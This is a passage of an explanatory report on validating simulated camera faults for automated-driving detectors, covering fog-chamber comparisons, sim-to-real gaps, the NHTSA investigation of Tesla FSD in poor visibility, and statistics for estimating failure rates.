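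The way they counted objects is a more likely cause. A crack affects only part of an image, so they scored only the objects inside the cracked region. If the score without a crack covers a different group of pedestrians, the columns aren't comparable. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers:

| Pedestrians | Number | Found without crack | Number behind crack | Found through crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
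| Near | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Far | 80 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 28 (28%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The crack in this example only makes detection worse, yet the share of pedestrians found rises from 28% to 60% because most of the people behind it are near the camera. The paper doesn't give the number or size of the pedestrians in each column, so this explanation remains a guess. Other scores also suggest problems with the evaluation. On MS-COCO, a general collection of photographs, the detector's AP for people was 0.035% even without a crack, far below what a working detector achieves.

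The photographed cracks are also only partly real. Someone took or edited each picture to sell as a stock image, probably with the glass in focus and lit to make the cracks stand out. The program then blended it into the street scene in the same way as a simulated crack. The comparison can therefore show whether the simulated pattern of lines is plausible, but not whether the blending is realistic, because both kinds of crack were blended the same way. Prabhakar and colleagues could have used the windshield trial for a better test by simulating that particular crack on clean images of the same moving vehicle and comparing the detections frame by frame.

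They measured realism with the Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is

D = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

summed over all possible values of x, and it is zero if the two are identical. The simulated and photographed cracks had a divergence of 0.36. As a control, Prabhakar and colleagues compared KITTI's street scenes with pictures of cats and got 2.434.

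Cat images are a very lenient baseline, since almost any two sets of broken-glass images will resemble each other more than street scenes resemble cats. The divergence also compares whole sets of images, whereas a detector can fail because of a small area. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall fills about 0.1% of a 1280×720 frame, so erasing the person hardly changes the overall image. The paper's summary concludes that the crack filters cause no significant shift in the distribution of images. If so, the divergence is insensitive to a change that lowered a detector's AP by 40 points. It supports a claim that the cracks look broadly similar, but the table shows that they affect a detector differently.

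### Real fog in a chamber

Fog chambers make properly paired tests possible. The French public agency Cerema has one in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The chamber can produce fog with droplets averaging 2 or 6 micrometres across, and operators can vary the visibility continuously and measure it live. The French PRISSMA project also lists weather-testing facilities in Ingolstadt, Germany, and at the Japanese research institute JARI.

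*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) compares the YOLOv3 detector's results in real and simulated fog. A camera recorded 100 pedestrians in Cerema's chamber, in clear air and in fog. A program then added fog to the clear images, using the equation from the second section and the visibility measured when the pedestrian stood at the same place in the chamber fog. The score is essentially AP on a scale from 0 to 1, and the values below are the paper's results for a visibility of about 23 metres and a strict overlap threshold of 0.7.

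| Pedestrians | Clear air | Chamber fog | Computed fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accessory that changes their outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Small accessory, such as a backpack | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Large accessory, such as an open umbrella | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Computed fog lowered the detector's score for all pedestrians by 0.15, while chamber fog lowered it by 0.09, so the simulation exaggerated the damage by about two-thirds. The paper gives the difference as about 10%, but that is a percentage of the score, not of the drop. The simulation did rank the three groups correctly, so an engineer could have used it to learn that people with large accessories are the hardest to detect, but not to find out how much fog the detector tolerates.

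Visibility in the fog chamber varied, so the error can be expressed in metres. The detector scored 0.50 in real fog with a visibility of 19 to 21 metres, the same as in computed fog at about 23 metres. The computed fog therefore acted like real fog with a visibility about 3 metres shorter. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, that difference reduces the remaining contrast from 7.4% to 5%. Fluctuations in the chamber don't explain the gap, because the detector scored almost the same (0.51) when the computed fog had a constant visibility of 23 metres.

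According to the paper, the suspected cause is the airlight, the A in the fog equation. The program estimated it by averaging the brightest tenth of the pixels in each image, which may include a lamp or a white wall. In Gruyer and colleagues' comparison with a Monte Carlo simulation, the same equation made the fog too easy to see through. The size and even the direction of the error evidently depend on the scene and on how the programmer sets the airlight, so a tester can't assume that the equation always makes the test harder than real fog would.

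The chamber is 30 metres long, so it can't test the detection of a pedestrian 60 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 10 metres, the detector's score fell to 0.08, which is too low for a useful comparison. With only two pedestrians, the score in fog typically varied by about 30% depending on who they were, and it took 15 pedestrians to bring this below 10%. A comparison that used different people for the real and computed fog could easily produce a 10% gap by chance, so it is valuable to use the same people in both. According to the paper, major current test standards use a single standardised pedestrian.

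Simulating light in more detail may produce more realistic fog than the standard equation does. *SynFog* (2024) compares a mist-filled glass box 1.5 metres long with an exact virtual copy. As the mist thickened, the red, green and blue values in the detailed simulation followed the same trends as in photographs of the real box, while those from the standard equation didn't. The comparison covers only the fog's appearance in a short box, so it doesn't show how much a detector on a street would benefit. *MuFoRa* provides recordings of traffic objects in measured fog and rain, with baseline tests of newer detectors, YOLO11 and the transformer-based DETR. Testers could use the recordings as the real half of further paired tests.

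### Rain on the windshield and at an intersection

Evidence about simulated rain is weaker. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach* (2023) added fog, rain, windshield droplets about 2 mm across and defective pixels to images from VTD, a driving simulator. It retrained a Faster R-CNN detector on these images and then tested it on two datasets that the paper calls real-world. The detector performed much worse on those datasets than in the simulation.

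That result is weak evidence about the simulated weather. One of the datasets, Foggy Cityscapes, consists of real street photographs with computed fog, so the test compared two simulated fogs. The other, DAWN, contains photographs taken in real bad weather, but on different streets with different vehicles. A detector retrained on rendered streets may do badly on any photograph, even one taken in sunshine. The paper's last experiment supports this explanation, because adding 800 ordinary, fault-free photographs to the training data greatly improved detection in real bad weather.

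Some evidence suggests that training on simulated faults helps a detector handle real ones. The detector trained on simulated fog, droplets and pixel defects did better on the real-weather photographs than one trained only on clean simulator images. But it also trained on four times as many images, which may explain part of the improvement.

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, compared real and simulated rain at the same place. Their team at TNO rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven in a game engine, using aerial photographs and 3D models of the buildings. They matched the lighting and weather of four real videos but placed the vehicles at random, so the scenes are similar rather than paired. They then ran a large and a small version of YOLOv8 on both. These are the average AP values for vehicles, with a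 generous overlap requirement of 0.25:

| Condition | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Daylight and rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night and rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the simulation of a rainy night nearly matches the real street for the large detector, with 0.61 against 0.59, but only because two errors cancel out. The simulation made darkness much too hard and rain too easy. On the real street, darkness lowered the detector's score by 3 points and rain at night lowered it by another 15. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 17 points and the rain then raised it by 3. An engineer who relied on the simulation would try to improve the detector's night vision when the real problem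 was rain in the dark.

Fokkinga and colleagues thought their simulated rain looked realistic, more so than the rain in an established simulated dataset. They suggest that real rain and darkness add noise and other defects that the simulation lacks. They describe a wet, reflective road in the simulated rain but don't mention drops on the camera's window, and missing drops could be part of the explanation. The evidence is also thin, because each real condition consists of 60 labelled frames from one 15-minute video. If the traffic on the rainy night happened to be harder to detect, some of the 15 points would not be due to rain.

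### Some of the gap is in the labels

Fokkinga and colleagues also used Virtual KITTI 2, a close digital copy of five drives from the KITTI recordings. There, the same two detectors found roughly the same drives easy and difficult:

| Drive | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| City road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 |
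| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Across these averages, the correlation between real and simulated scores is 0.90 for the large detector and 0.87 for the small one. Across the four conditions at the intersection in Eindhoven, it is only about 0.6 for each detector. Four points are too few for a firm conclusion, but in this study the simulations were better at predicting which street is difficult than which weather is.

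Part of the remaining difference comes from the labels. On the crowded city street, the real images had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the virtual copies had 5,327. People labelled the photographs and left out many partly hidden cars, while the simulator labelled nearly all of them, including some that a person can hardly see. An unlabelled car that the large detector found in a photograph counted as a false detection, and a hidden car that it failed to find in the virtual copy counted as a miss. The detector had 3,028 false detections and 345 misses on the real images, compared with 913 false detections and 1,681 misses on the virtual ones. Much of this difference may come from the labelling rather than from how the detector responds to simulated images.

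The copies were also incomplete. One frame of the forest road shows at least five cars in the photograph but only three in the virtual version. Before attributing a gap to a simulator's rendering, testers should check that both versions contain the same objects and follow the same labelling rules.

With hundreds of frames, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter to an engineer. For the second drive in the table, the large detector averaged 0.50 on both versions, but a frame-by-frame test still found a significant difference. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, such as 3 points of AP, and check whether the gap is smaller than that.

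Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a check that doesn't need labelled photographs. They compared how the detector's confidence changes with distance in real and simulated images. At the intersection, distance explained only about 4% of the variation in confidence in the simulated images, too little to be useful. They conclude that validating a simulation without real data remains an open problem.

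Fokkinga and colleagues cite a larger comparison between SHIFT, a simulated dataset with more than 70 hours of driving, and BDD100K, a real one. Changes in weather and lighting lowered detection scores in similar ways in both, but detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the simulated ones. This may be because real sunshine causes glare and hard shadows that the simulator reproduces too weakly.

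### From images to driving

A detector may make similar mistakes in simulation and in reality even when the car behaves differently. In a 2023 study, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran the same lane-keeping network design on a small physical Donkey Car and on its simulated counterpart. The distribution of steering angles was similar in both, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. Small steering errors can add up in a closed loop. A car that points 1° off course drifts 17 centimetres sideways over 10 metres, although a 1° error would barely show in a chart of steering angles. The team therefore concluded that it had to test the whole car, not just compare the network's outputs.

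The simulated car and the physical car also received the same image corruptions. Most failures in the simulation happened again on the physical car, but some occurred on only one of the two. This supports testing with simulated streets and vehicles, but it doesn't validate the simulated faults, because the corruptions were artificial on both cars. Real condensation on the camera might have caused different failures than a blur filter applied to its images.

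The network was also less certain of its decisions in the real world. Stocco's team used this uncertainty to choose which simulated drives to repeat on the physical car. Their selection saved 51% of the testing time, or about 13 hours, but resulted in 24% unnecessary runs and 5% missed ones. Missing a few important runs may be acceptable during development, when engineers want to find as many problems as possible in a short time, but it would be harder to justify in a final safety test.

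### Making simulator images look like photographs

If rendered images are the problem, a generative model can make them look more like photographs before the detector receives them. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) for this. In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, mistakes for real ones. This GAN, trained on photographs of European cities, turns the simulator's map of roads, cars and buildings into a realistic street image with the same layout. A genetic search then looks for varied scenes in which a segmentation network fails.

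The segmentation network's median IoU for cars was 0.77 on the images found with the GAN and 0.84 on those found with the simulator alone. In at least a quarter of the images found with the GAN, the network didn't identify any car pixels correctly. Attaoui and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the GAN makes testing more effective.

A low score can also mean that the car is missing from the picture. The GAN is supposed to keep every object in place, but Attaoui and colleagues found that it made distant cars disappear. They also tested TACTIC, a rival method that changes the weather in real photographs. Its rain and daytime snow lowered the median IoU to 0.10 because it generated images with no visible cars, so these were false failures. Attaoui and colleagues' own search is designed to reject images that don't match the simulator's map, but they don't establish how many of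 the remaining zero scores are real detector errors.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested a network for a Mars rover, and there the GAN had the opposite effect. The median IoU over all terrain types was 0.49 with the GAN and 0.32 without it. This time, they attribute the lower score to unrealistic simulator images, which cause mistakes that wouldn't occur in actual use. This is plausible because their Mars simulator was much cruder than the street simulator. But they are then interpreting a low score as a success in the street test and as a defect in the Mars test.

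To find out whether translation narrows the gap, testers need photographs of the scenes they simulate. On KITTI's crowded city street, for example, the large YOLOv8 detector scored 0.75 on the photographs and 0.63 on the virtual copies. Testers would first have to correct the labels. They could then translate the copies with a GAN, run the detector again and see whether the score moves toward 0.75. They would also have to check that the detector finds and misses the same cars as in the photographs.

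## What has happened on real roads when cameras were impaired?

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in glare, fog and dust. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone, with no radar or lidar to detect what the cameras miss. Its crashes are therefore a useful comparison for the hazards found in simulators.

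### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reports of Teslas crashing after they entered areas of poor visibility with FSD engaged, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The reports were made under a 2021 standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. One of the cars, a 2021 Model Y according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, killed a pedestrian. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* places that crash in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

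On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. It can lead to a recall, but it is not yet a finding that the cars are defective. The table compares the two stages, using the 2024 document, its successor (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), and NHTSA's two letters to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

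| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to examine |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not respond properly to poor visibility | FSD does not detect that its view is impaired and warn the driver properly |
| FSD counts as involved if engaged within | 30 seconds before the crash | 15 seconds before the crash |

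The number of vehicles grew partly because the analysis also covers cars from 2025 and 2026. It includes every vehicle under investigation, whether or not the vehicle is known to have failed. The crash count depends on the time limit in the last row. If FSD handed over control 20 seconds before a crash, the crash would count under the first definition but not the second.

NHTSA first investigated whether FSD could handle poor visibility. It now mainly investigates whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. A system that gave an early warning in every fog bank could pass the second test even if it couldn't drive in fog at all.

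In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to answer 24 requests for information by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about the individual crashes and its design changes. NHTSA granted an extension to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends reported in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* that the analysis was still under way.

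### Warnings just before impact

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD again gave a late warning or none. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency doesn't make clear whether this last finding applies to all nine crashes.

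The detector and the runtime monitor can fail together because the same glare or dust affects both. Suppose the detector misses the car ahead in 1 of 100 encounters and the monitor fails to warn in 1 of 100. If these failures were independent, both would fail in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the same low sun causes both failures, both could fail in close to 1 of 100.

A warning also has to leave the driver enough time. At 97 km/h, a driver who needs 1.8 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 100 metres before stopping. The car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds at constant speed, so if the warning comes any later, the driver can't avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. In Rubaiyat and colleagues' simulations, some of openpilot's first alerts came early enough to meet the 3.7-second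 limit and others did not.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking out of the side window could easily miss a silent message on a screen. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

The agency suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was limiting FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has also asked Tesla whether several of the company's public claims are accurate. In one, chief executive Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

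### Tesla's update and its limits

Tesla introduced software to detect impaired visibility when it began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier warning could still have come too late.

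When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Even a completed update may not solve the problem. In a case about traffic rules rather than impaired cameras, NHTSA began reviewing a software fix in 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

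Tesla has also claimed that a capability called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the name means that the network uses the sensor's raw values, this could preserve differences in brightness that image processing would remove. It couldn't recover detail from pixels that the sun has driven to their maximum value, or contrast that fog removes before the light reaches the car. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's tests and for an assessment of whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

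Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't in the letter, and the title alone is poor evidence that Tesla thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

### The case for cameras alone

Musk, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, argues that radar lowered the quality of the signal and that people drive with their eyes. The first point has some merit, since a faulty second sensor can mislead the software, as the tilted lidar did in Tian and colleagues' tests of Apollo. The comparison with human eyes is less convincing in glare or fog, because people crash in those conditions too. A person can also lower the sun visor or slow down when the view is poor, but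 a camera system will not adjust if it fails to detect the problem.

An earlier investigation offers some support for Tesla. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after drivers reported that their cars suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. Complaints had risen after Tesla switched to cameras alone, but they also rose after news of a recall for a similar problem, so publicity may explain part of the increase. Tesla then changed its software. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the time of writing. NHTSA closed the investigation, citing the decline in incidents, Tesla's actions and the low hazard.

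Tesla evidently reduced needless braking without returning to radar. Requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes can have this effect, but the car may then miss more real obstacles. In its July letter, NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes led to more missed detections.

Neither investigation compares these cars with radar-equipped cars in the same fog, so they don't establish how many of the crashes radar would have prevented. Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light. Radar would probably have helped most with the vehicles ahead that FSD lost track of, and less with a pedestrian, who reflects radar weakly.

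### Which simulated failures have happened on the road?

| Failure in simulation | Closest match in these investigations |
|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian in heavy smoke | FSD car killed a pedestrian in poor visibility |
| Software misses or misclassifies nearby objects | FSD lost or never detected vehicles ahead |
| No alert before the hazard | Late or absent alerts in FSD crashes |
| Condensation causes a false detection | Sudden braking with nothing ahead, but no known link to condensation |
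| Wrong colours make the car misread traffic lights | None |
| Pixel dropout or a cracked lens hides objects | None |

The simulated failures that most resemble the real crashes are missed objects and late warnings. The camera had a poor view both when a pedestrian was hit in SiMOOD's simulated smoke and when a pedestrian was killed in Arizona, though the physical causes may have been quite different. NHTSA gives glare, fog and dust as examples of conditions in the original four crashes, but does not say which condition was present in each.

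Some simulations would have understated the danger of fog. Fog did no harm in the openpilot tests, and lens mist did almost none in the Apollo tests, but both systems had a second sensor to measure distance, which FSD lacks.

NHTSA's documents attribute none of the nine crashes to condensation, smoke, dirt on a lens or a failed image sensor. This is weak evidence that such crashes are rare, because the investigation covers only visibility problems that the car cannot overcome, such as airborne particles and bright light. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. Smoke fits this description of the investigation's scope, and NHTSA has asked how far FSD can detect objects in it, but a damaged image sensor does not. Dirt may still be a practical problem, since Tesla's release notes from December 2024 mention improvements to camera cleaning and the handling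 of blocked views.

Combined faults are even harder to find in crash reports. Dust on a windshield can turn moderate glare into severe glare by scattering sunlight into the camera, yet a report may list only "glare". Investigators would need the camera images from before the crash to recognise the combination. NHTSA has asked for video and vehicle logs, which could also show whether an object was faintly visible when FSD missed it.

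### Gaps in the reports

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD. The agency believes this could have caused under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla also reported the Arizona crash almost seven months after it happened, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) mentions numerous other reports that came several months or more after the crash. NHTSA is conducting an audit to check whether any reports are still missing and whether the submitted ones contain all the required data (NHTSA, 2025).

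NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis. The public also sees little of what the agency receives, as Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also described redacted records as an obstacle to learning what had happened. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. A report that Autopilot or FSD was engaged doesn't establish that a camera was impaired.

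On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. It is too early to add this crash to the nine because, according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

### Why nine crashes do not give a failure rate

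Even a complete list of crashes would give no failure rate without the distance driven in each condition. Suppose a fleet records these invented figures with its driving system engaged:

| Condition | Distance driven | Crashes | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 990 million km | 99 | 0.1 |
| Glare | 9 million km | 6 | 0.67 |
| Fog | 1 million km | 3 | 3 |

Glare causes twice as many crashes as fog, but the crash rate per kilometre is 4.5 times as high in fog as in glare. If drivers usually switched the system off in fog and used it for only 100,000 km in those conditions, the three fog crashes would mean a rate of 30 per million km.

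The small number of crashes adds uncertainty. If nine crashes happen by chance over a given distance, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17. The late warnings don't give a failure rate for FSD's monitor either, because a list of crashes leaves out most of the monitor's successes. When a warning comes early and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report.

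NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Tesla could estimate the distance driven in poor visibility by matching its cars' positions and times with weather records. For glare, it could also use the sun's height and the car's direction. FSD's own record of poor visibility would be a bad substitute, because it leaves out conditions that FSD fails to detect. If FSD detected fog on only a quarter of the foggy kilometres, the calculated crash rate in fog would be four times too high.

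## Can a simulated failure rate predict a real one?

We can't calculate a failure rate for impaired cameras from crash reports because nobody publishes the distance driven in each condition, and measuring one on the road would take far too long. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. It also notes that Waymo had already reported more than 15 billion miles in simulation. Simulators can therefore cover enough distance, but it is harder to show that failures occur as often on the road as they do in simulation.

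### Three claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | The detector can miss a pedestrian through a wet lens | One repeatable case, with a fault that a real camera can have |
| One fault is worse than another | Condensation causes more misses than fog | Both faults tested on the same encounters at comparable severity, with simulation errors too small to reverse the order |
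| Failures occur at a certain rate | The detector misses 0.3% of pedestrians | Accurate failure rates for every condition, and the share of real encounters in each |

A tester needs only one good case to show that a failure can happen. It doesn't matter how the tester found the case, so a genetic search is fine. The main doubt is whether the simulated fault is realistic, and repeating the test with a real camera can settle that. The camera failures that Tian and colleagues reproduced on their small vehicle are therefore better established than those that occurred only in simulation.

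A simulator can rank two faults correctly even if its miss rates are wrong. If it doubles the miss rate for both fog and condensation, their order stays the same. The order can change if the error affects one fault more than the other. Suppose the simulator gives a miss rate of 10% in condensation and 5% in fog. If the fog rate is accurate but the simulated condensation is too harsh and the real rate is 4%, fog is actually the worse fault. Fokkinga and colleagues' simulated intersection had this problem, because it exaggerated the effect of darkness and understated that of rain.

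A failure rate needs the most evidence of any result from simulation, because an error can make it wrong without changing any ranking. The real rate also depends on how often each weather condition and sensor fault occurs on the road, which a simulator can't determine.

### Exposure times failure rate

The overall failure rate R is the sum, over all conditions, of the exposure e multiplied by the failure rate r in that condition:

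R = e₁·r₁ + e₂·r₂ + … + eₙ·rₙ

In this invented example, an encounter means the car approaches a pedestrian in its path, and a miss means the detector doesn't find the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

| Condition | Exposure | Misses per encounter | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| Smoke or fog | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| Condensation | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
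| All | 100% | | 0.297% |

The detector misses about 0.30% of pedestrians overall. When present, condensation is twice as likely as fog to cause a miss, but fog is twice as common, so the two contribute equally to the total. An engineer ranking the faults has to choose whether to compare them by risk per encounter or by total misses.

If condensation affects 3% of encounters instead of 1%, and clear encounters fall to 95%, the total rises to about 0.50%, even though the detector and the simulator haven't changed. Doubling the miss rate in condensation to 20%, with the original exposures, raises the total to only about 0.40%. A tester could measure the miss rate accurately and still get a total that is far off because of a poor guess about how often lenses fog up.

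The exposures and the failure rates must also use the same unit. Weather records might show fog for 2% of the hours in a year, but if half as many people walk in fog, fog accounts for only about 1% of encounters. The conditions must not overlap either. On a cold, damp morning, a car may have both fog in front of the lens and condensation on it, and that combination needs its own row. If it occurs in 0.2% of encounters and the detector then misses 40% of pedestrians, it contributes 0.08 percentage points, almost as much as all other fog.

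Missing a pedestrian doesn't always lead to a crash, and a detector with a good score can still cause one. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for detector errors that barely lower the score but still make a car break a driving rule. In the CARLA simulator, they removed one vehicle at a time from the list of objects the planner receives. If the car crashed, they searched for the shortest gap in the detections that still caused a crash, and restored as many of the missing detections as they could without preventing it. They found such errors for two planners, in city and highway scenarios. The harmful errors were isolated among the planners' possible inputs, which suggests that random tests would seldom find them.

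Predicting crashes therefore requires a third factor in each product in the formula, the probability that a miss leads to a crash. This probability can differ between conditions because some faults hide a pedestrian for longer than others.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

Exposure is the least certain input for most camera faults. Weather stations record fog, but not moisture on a camera's window. Secci and Ceccarelli found no published frequencies for any of their 26 camera failures. Exposure also varies between fleets. Cars parked outdoors in a humid city will have more condensation than cars kept in a heated garage.

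Severity causes a similar problem within each row. The 10% miss rate in condensation is an average, and it could come from 2% in light condensation and 50% in heavy condensation if one wet lens in six has heavy condensation. A tester who runs equal numbers of light and heavy cases gets 26% instead, which raises the total from 0.30% to 0.46%. Avoiding this error requires measurements of how wet real lenses get, which Possenti and colleagues' uncalibrated severity levels can't replace.

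The formula counts encounters with unlisted faults as clear, so the exposures still add up to 100%. If a cracked lens affects 0.05% of encounters and makes the detector miss 60% of pedestrians in them, leaving it out lowers the predicted failure rate by 0.03 percentage points, a tenth of the total.

The simulator may also be biased differently in each condition, and these biases can cancel in the overall rate. Suppose the simulated miss rates are 5% in fog and 10% in condensation, but the real rates are 8% and 4%. The total is still 0.297%, so engineers who checked only the overall rate would miss the errors. Suppose the company then expands to a coastal city where 6% of encounters are in fog and 93% are in clear conditions. The simulation predicts a rate of 0.49% there, but the real rate is 0.61%. Engineers therefore need to check each condition separately before they apply the results to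 a new place.

Even with a perfect simulator, chance causes some error in the estimate. With 1,000 runs in each of the three conditions, the tester can expect 100 misses in condensation, 50 in fog and only one in clear weather. The clear runs will produce no misses in about 37% of test series and three or more in about 8%. The estimated overall miss rate is 0.20% if the clear runs produce no misses and 0.49% if they produce three. Clear weather may seem the least interesting condition, but it can need the most runs because any error in its rate applies to 97% of encounters.

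### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

A good detector may produce no failures at all in a test, but this doesn't mean its failure rate is zero. If the true rate in the simulator is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 runs,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A handy approximation is 3/n. The tester can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

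This bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 3,000 runs follow the exposures in the example, only 30 of them have condensation. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, so the detector could do very badly with condensation on the lens and still have a good chance of passing the test.

The runs also have to be independent, and successive camera frames are not. Take 3,000 frames from 100 encounters, with 30 frames from each. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

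n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. With a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth only about 194 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. A test without failures gives no information about ρ, so it is safer to count each encounter once. That gives 100 tests and a bound of 3%. Even separate encounters aren't fully independent if they all take place on one street with the same few pedestrian models, because a new random path doesn't change the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

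More runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in simulation, but they don't remove the simulator's bias. Suppose every simulated pedestrian wears a light coat, while a third of real pedestrians wear dark coats and the detector misses 3% of those people even in clear air. The real miss rate is then at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% upper bound from 3,000 successful runs. A million successful runs would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the real miss rate would still be at least 1%.

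### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Random runs are an inefficient way to study rare conditions. Suppose dense smoke occurs in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses half of all pedestrians in dense smoke but almost none otherwise. The overall miss rate is about 0.005%. A test of 10,000 random encounters includes, on average, one with dense smoke, so it will usually produce either no misses or one. The estimated miss rate will be 0% or 0.01%, and both are too far from the true rate to be much use.

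Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur in real driving, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference. The tester gives every failure a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of its condition in real driving and q is the probability of the tester selecting that condition. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

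In the smoke example, the tester could use dense smoke in half of the 10,000 runs. The detector misses pedestrians in about 2,500 of those 5,000. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weights add to 0.5. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 0.005%, with a random error of about 3%.

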